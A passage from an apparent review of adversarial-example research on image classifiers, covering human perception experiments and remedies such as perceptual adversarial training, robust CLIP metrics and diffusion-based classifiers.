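| Images like television static | Eight images for each label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
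| Perturbed digits | The nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | Two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | Two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

People do agree with the network, but mostly to a modest degree, and much of the agreement comes from a few images that plainly resembled their labels. Dujmović and colleagues also tested ten of the fooling images with four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared some visible feature with the image, this fell to 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. For example, the choices for an image containing a glowing orange curve were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network was more than 99% confident in its answer, but people seem to have used the curve only to rule out unsuitable labels.

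Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A classifier with a fixed list of classes can't express this difference, and neither can a person choosing between two labels. The same limitation applies to the BigGAN images, some of which are ambiguous. Still, when participants said they were certain, most of the others agreed with them about 93% of the time, so they were probably doing more than picking the less unlikely label.

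### A bias too weak to notice

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, between 2 and 16 brightness levels, and gave people as long as they liked. In their most careful design, about 390 participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side. For example, one version of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. If people were choosing the more distorted version, their answer would not depend on the question.

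Across the four perturbation sizes, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 56% of the time. With changes of only 2 levels, they chose it 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable effect (d = 0.18). We would expect this rate if the perturbation determined one answer in 25 and people guessed the rest. At that size, a network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose the favoured version 85.3% of the time, the rate we would expect if the perturbation determined about seven answers in ten.

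Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet50 hardly affected people, which seems to conflict with these results. But their participants named the animal in a single picture, so a bias of a few percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Veerabadran and colleagues also found few errors when people classified one perturbed picture. Veerabadran's perturbations had to work on six networks at once, which probably removes much of what is peculiar to any one network.

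The bias partly depends on visible structure. In another experiment, people compared perturbations made with transformers against those made with convolutional networks, and clearly preferred the transformers' versions as examples of the target class (d = 0.91). The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges.

### What "imperceptible" can mean

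Researchers often call adversarial perturbations imperceptible. This can mean that people can't see the change, that they see it but don't change their label, or that it has no effect on any judgment they make. The experiments with small perturbations show that the last of these is false in some cases. These results don't affect the formal definitions of the two failures, which depend only on the oracle's label. If a perturbation lowers the share of people who answer "dog" from 95% to 91%, the majority label is still "dog".

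Elsayed and colleagues argue that the definition of an adversarial example should not require it to be imperceptible or to differ from human judgment, because then no adversarial example for people could exist. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but there is no such independent standard for labelling photographs. They therefore treat the answer people give without a time limit as the true label, and count a different answer after 63 milliseconds as a mistake.

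The choice of oracle affects how we describe the larger perturbations in the 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues. Suppose most people see a cat in a picture that originally showed a dog, and longer viewing makes little difference. We could say that the perturbation fooled them, but if people are the oracle, it changed the picture's true label.

People may also resist the smallest perturbations because they can't see them, rather than because they have better categories. Zhou and Firestone point out that some perturbations are too small for a screen to display, and others are too faint for the eye to detect. A network still receives the exact pixel values. When a person classifies such an image correctly, this doesn't show that they can ignore the perturbation.

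### Why people are hard to test in the same way

Every perturbation in these experiments came from a network, so the tests can reveal only those human weaknesses that networks share. In the BigGAN study, the four robust classifiers agreed with people less often on images aimed at those classifiers (about half the time) than on images aimed at other classifiers (about two-thirds of the time). No experiment used images aimed at people, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether individual people have comparable weaknesses of their own.

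Their search method needs no gradient, so in principle it could target a person directly. But a single search can test up to 11,000 images, which could take around 18 hours at the six seconds or so that their participants spent on each image. A person's response also gives much less information than the exact probability a classifier reports. The monkey experiments come closest to targeting an individual, because the researchers fitted their model to each animal, but that model covered only about ten recording sites.

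Only a task with an independent right answer, such as the one with two concentric spheres, could reveal an excessive invariance that all people share. We could show that one person ignores a change of meaning by comparing that person's answers with everyone else's. But if everyone ignored the same change, the oracle's label would stay the same, and the change would count as a nuisance by definition.

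## Can training reduce both failures?

Adversarial training protects a network against small perturbations, but on handwritten digits it can also make the network ignore changes that turn one digit into another. Researchers have tried other approaches that might reduce both failures, changing the loss, the training images, the distance measure or the kind of classifier. Each approach has helped with at least one failure, but researchers have not yet shown that any classifier for photographs avoids both.

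### Taking the label out of the unused variables

With independence cross-entropy, Jacobsen and colleagues tried to keep information about the label in an invertible network's logits, zₛ, and out of its unused variables, zₙ. The loss adds a second classifier, D, that receives only zₙ:

min over θ, max over φ of E[ −log p(y | zₛ) + log D(y | zₙ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, φ is the weights of D, and y is the correct label. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the logarithm of the probability that D gives to the correct label. Training adjusts φ to raise this probability and θ to lower it. If zₙ ends up containing no information about which of ten equally common digits an image shows, D can do no better than give each digit a probability of 0.1. Jacobsen and colleagues also added a likelihood term, which makes training more stable and encourages the logits and the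 unused variables to be independent.

They prove a theorem about what happens when someone alters the pictures. It makes three assumptions, where I is mutual information and "alt" marks the altered pictures:

- in the training data, the unused variables contain no information about the label, so I(y; zₙ) = 0;
- altering the pictures does not add any, so I_alt(y; zₙ) ≤ I(y; zₙ);
- knowing the unused variables does not make the logits more informative, so I_alt(y; zₛ | zₙ) ≤ I_alt(y; zₛ).

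Under these assumptions, the logits contain all the information about the label that the altered pictures contain. The proof is short. The first two assumptions make I_alt(y; zₙ) zero. Since an invertible network loses nothing, I_alt(y; x) equals I_alt(y; zₙ) + I_alt(y; zₛ | zₙ), which is therefore at most I_alt(y; zₛ). The logits can't contain more information than the picture they come from, so the two quantities are equal. (The printed theorem has the training pictures on one side of the equation, but the proof concerns only the altered ones.)

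This guarantee concerns only information, so a network could satisfy it and still give wrong answers, for example by calling every altered 3 an 8 and every altered 8 a 3.

The two-number classifier shows another gap. Its score is 0.1x₁ + 5x₂, and we previously kept x₁ as the unused output. Suppose we keep x₂ instead, and x₂ is independent of the label in ordinary data. The unused output then contains no information about the label, as the theorem requires. But the score is the same, so (1, −0.03) is still a sensitivity-based example and (−1, 0.04) is still an invariance-based one. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who chooses x₂ according to the label, because x₂ then becomes informative. The score and the unused output both depend on x₂, so making them fully independent would rule out this solution. The likelihood term may therefore matter a great deal.

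On MNIST, the new loss left the test error almost unchanged, at 0.38% compared with 0.39%. A separate classifier trained on the unused variables now got 27.70% of digits wrong, up from 0.34%. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the loss removed most of the label information from these variables. But by Fano's inequality, an error rate of 27.70% means that the variables must still contain at least 1.6 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify a digit, so the theorem's first assumption did not hold.

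The loss still reduced excessive invariance. When the researchers kept the logits fixed and gradually changed the unused variables, the digits in the published pictures changed in style but not in identity. On shiftMNIST, after the extra pixel that gave away the label was removed, the network trained with the loss made 34.7% errors, compared with 57.1% for the same network trained without it. With randomised background textures, errors fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. The paper also reports an improvement of about 38 percentage points, but that figure compares the new method with a ResNet, which has a different design.

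Jacobsen and colleagues did not report attacks within a norm bound, and they tested the loss only on versions of MNIST. The method also needs an invertible network, because an ordinary network has no complete set of unused variables to use as input to D.

### Training on changes known to be harmless

If we know that some feature doesn't affect the label, we can vary it at random during training so that it no longer predicts anything. Tramèr and colleagues suggested this as a way to keep networks from relying on overly robust features. They tested it on MNIST by combining small movements of the digit with adversarial training:

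1. Rotate and shift each training digit slightly, in ten random ways.
2. Run 40 steps of PGD on each version, within an l∞ bound.
3. Train on the version with the highest loss, using the original label.

They repeated this with bounds from 0 to 0.4. Networks did not train properly when the bound started at 0.25 or more, so for those bounds the researchers started at 0.2 and raised it in steps.

As the bound grew, the networks less often kept the original label under every combination of movement and perturbation. This drop in robust accuracy is partly useful, because it can be a sign that the bound is too large. A rotated 3 can come close to an 8, and the networks are trained to answer "3" everywhere in a region around one picture and "8" everywhere in a region around the other. If the two regions overlap, no classifier can meet both requirements.

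The networks trained this way also agreed with people more often on digits whose label had changed within an l∞ bound of 0.4. But those trained with large bounds still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps but isn't enough to resist both kinds of attack.

The test probably favours augmentation, because the invariance attack also starts by rotating and shifting training digits. In photographs, harmless changes include lighting, viewpoint and background, and nobody can list them all. Training on the wrong selection may backfire, as it did in Dong and Qin's graph experiment.

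### Using a distance closer to human vision

Changing the distance measure addresses the problem with norm bounds more directly. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) replaces pixel norms with a version of LPIPS. This is the l2 distance between the two images' network activations, taken from every layer and rescaled. Perceptual adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the attacker may make any change within a given LPIPS distance.

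To test whether LPIPS tracks what people notice, the researchers collected about 14,000 judgments of 2,800 pairs of pictures. Participants saw an original and an attacked version for a second each and said whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people saw a difference. This is strong evidence that LPIPS tracks what people notice on average for each kind of attack, but it doesn't show that LPIPS is equally accurate for individual pictures.

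The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The column for five attacks counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under each of l∞ perturbations, l2 perturbations, JPEG-style changes, small spatial distortions and recolouring. The last column gives accuracy under an attack that searches within an LPIPS bound.

| Training | Unmodified pictures | l∞ attack | l2 attack | All five attacks | LPIPS attack |
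|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, l∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, distance from the network being trained | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, distance from AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Perceptual training more than doubled accuracy against all five attacks, although it used none of them. But the strongest LPIPS attack still made the best network misclassify nearly every picture, and accuracy on unmodified pictures fell by 13 to 17 points.

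Laidlaw and colleagues did not test pictures whose true label had changed, so the effect on invariance is unknown. In principle, a bound that includes only changes people can't see never forces a network to ignore a change of meaning. A larger bound or a wrong distance measure could. If the distance is computed from the network being trained, any two pictures with identical activations at every layer are at distance zero, even if they show different things. Such matches should be rare, since the early layers keep most of the information in the picture.

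### Robust networks as measures of similarity

Adversarial training can itself produce a better measure of distance. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to resist l∞ perturbations of 4/255. One of their methods uses no labels. It minimises

max over δ of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²,

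where φ_orig is the original encoder and φ the new one. The new encoder's output for an attacked picture should stay close to the original encoder's output for the unmodified picture.

The researchers then used NIGHTS, a collection of human judgments about which of two pictures looks more like a third. For one encoder design, ordinary CLIP matched people's choices 87.2% of the time on unmodified pictures and 0.0% under an l∞ attack. A robust version fine-tuned without labels scored 90.6% and 74.3%, and one fine-tuned with ImageNet labels scored 92.3% and 81.9%. Robust fine-tuning therefore improved agreement with people on unmodified pictures, although it made the same models less accurate at ordinary classification, as it usually does. The improvement on unmodified pictures disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned both the ordinary and the robust encoders on human judgments, with all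 of them scoring about 95%.

Croce and colleagues also searched for images whose encoder output matches that of a photograph, starting from noisy grey as in the metamer experiments. The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP, but with the robust encoders it resembled the photograph, including small details such as text, even though the output had only 640 numbers. Changing the starting point mostly shifted the resulting image slightly or mirrored it. This is encouraging evidence about invariance, but people did not label the results, and the search did not start from photographs of other objects, which are more likely to lead to invariance-based examples.

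Even a distance that perfectly matched human similarity judgments would not be "aligned" in the sense Tramèr and colleagues require. People may find a goose and a swan in the same pose more alike than two geese seen from different angles, but an aligned distance would have to put the two geese closer together.

### Modelling what each class looks like

Most classifiers learn only to tell classes apart. A generative classifier learns how likely a picture is within each class, p(x | y), and chooses the class that makes the picture most likely. In principle, it has to account for the whole picture, so it can't ignore part of an object just because another part is enough to identify it.

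In the two-number case, suppose x₁ follows a bell curve centered at 1 for positive images and at −1 for negative ones, while x₂ has the same distribution in both classes. When we compare the two likelihoods, x₂ cancels out and the result depends only on x₁, which fixes both failures.

An accurate generative model can still be fragile. In the two-class model that Ilyas and colleagues analysed, the most accurate classifier compares the true likelihoods, and it gives a weight of 100 to an input with a mean and standard deviation of 0.01. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 helps because it lowers the best weight for that input to 0.01/(0.01² + 0.1²), or about 1, while hardly changing the weight of an input with a mean and standard deviation of 1.

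Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, have this kind of noise built in. To classify a picture with one, we add noise, ask the model to remove it once for each class, and choose the class whose result is closest to the original:

answer = the class y with the lowest E[ wₜ ‖x − x̃(xₜ, y, t)‖² ]

Here xₜ is the picture with noise at level t, x̃ is the model's reconstruction for class y, and wₜ is a weight for each noise level.

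In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested three image generators this way, using descriptions such as "A bad photo of a dog". Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, while Parti builds a picture piece by piece. The human data came from 90 people and 17 sets of unusual pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its texture suggests something else. Error consistency measures whether a model and a person make mistakes on the same pictures, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match.

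| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on unusual pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per class | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large transformer | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

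The generative classifiers came close to people's average shape bias of 96%. Imagen's errors were the most human-like, though they matched people's errors much less consistently than two people's errors match each other. The last row is a reason for caution about shape bias, because adding diffusion-style noise to a ResNet-50 raised its shape bias from 21% to 78% but made it less accurate and its errors less like people's. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating pictures. Their main experiments didn't include adversarial attacks or matched activations.

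### Do generative classifiers resist attacks?

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, built a diffusion classifier for this purpose. It first adjusts the input to make it more probable under the model, then classifies the result. On CIFAR-10 with an l∞ bound of 8/255, it scored 75.67% under attacks adapted to the defence, nearly five points better than the best adversarially trained model they compared it with. This was also close to the score of RobustBench's leading model, although the tests differed.

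Using adapted attacks, Chen and colleagues also reduced the robust accuracy of DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model before passing them to an ordinary classifier, from 71.29% to 44.53%. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports even higher figures for a classifier based on Stable Diffusion, 79.52% under l∞ attacks and 81.18% under l2 attacks. But DiffPure also scored higher in that paper's l∞ test, at 57.94%, so the attack may have been weaker or the settings may have differed. JEM, an older generative classifier, scored only 10.13%, so a generative approach doesn't guarantee robustness.

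The theory behind the diffusion classifier suggests a possible problem with invariance. Chen and colleagues worked out that a diffusion model with the lowest possible loss on all the training and test pictures would favour the class whose examples among those pictures are closest to the input in l2 distance. A slightly perturbed goldfinch would remain closest to the original goldfinch, which explains the robustness. But so would the picture in which Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch with a pineapple, since it is much closer to the original than another photograph would normally be. The ideal classifier would therefore probably still label it "goldfinch". Real diffusion models also learn patterns that apply to new pictures, so they may avoid this mistake, but this still needs to be tested.

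Results on MNIST show that a classifier can do well on one test and badly on another. Tramèr and colleagues' tests included two generative classifiers, ABS and Binary-ABS. Binary-ABS kept the original label on 77% of digits under l∞ attacks of 0.3 and on 60% at 0.4. But when l∞ changes of the same sizes led people to relabel a digit, Binary-ABS almost never gave the new label. ABS gave it somewhat more often, though still less often than the undefended network did, and resisted only 8% of the l∞ attacks at 0.3. Yet ABS had done best on Golan and colleagues' controversial digits, which were generated from noise rather than by making small changes to real digits.

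Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative training might improve the boundaries between classes far from ordinary photographs, where adversarial training gives no guidance, but they note that nobody has yet tested this at the scale of ImageNet. The amount of computation is a major obstacle. With 1,000 classes and ten noise samples for each, a basic diffusion classifier needs 10,000 denoising passes to classify one picture, and a 100-step attack needs about a million. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by changing the network to produce the results for all classes at once. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports better accuracy under realistic changes in the data but describes the computation needed to use these classifiers as impractically high.

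Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, avoid this problem by using the diffusion model only during training. They add a term to adversarial training that rewards a classifier when its activations for an attacked picture resemble those of a fixed diffusion model. This improved accuracy on both unmodified and attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also found that adversarial training reduces the variety in a network's activations, while diffusion models keep more of it. Extra variety could help a network detect changes in meaning, but robust accuracy doesn't measure this.

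### What a fair test would measure

Among these remedies, the augmented networks and ABS have the most complete evidence, because Tramèr and colleagues tested them with both bounded attacks and human labels. But those results cover only digits and final answers. Croce and colleagues combined bounded attacks with matched activations on photographs, without asking people to label the matches. A fuller test would make three measurements on the same network and on an ordinary network of the same design:

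- **Attacks within a bound.** Testers would run AutoAttack and an attack adapted to the defence, then ask people whether the attacked pictures still show the original class.
- **Human labels on changed images.** Someone would change the content of photographs without consulting any network, and people would label the results, with "none of these" as an option. The set should include harmless changes of the same size, because a network that reacts to every change would otherwise score well.
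- **Matched activations.** Searches would start from noise and from photographs of other classes, and people would label the matches. For a diffusion classifier, testers would have to fix the random noise or average over many samples.

Agreement rates are also less certain when they come from fewer pictures. One of the MNIST tests used only 21 pictures, so an agreement rate near 50% is uncertain by about 21 percentage points either way. With 400 changed photographs, the uncertainty would be about five points.

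The measurements have to come from the same network because even a classifier that always gives the same answer can pass some of them.
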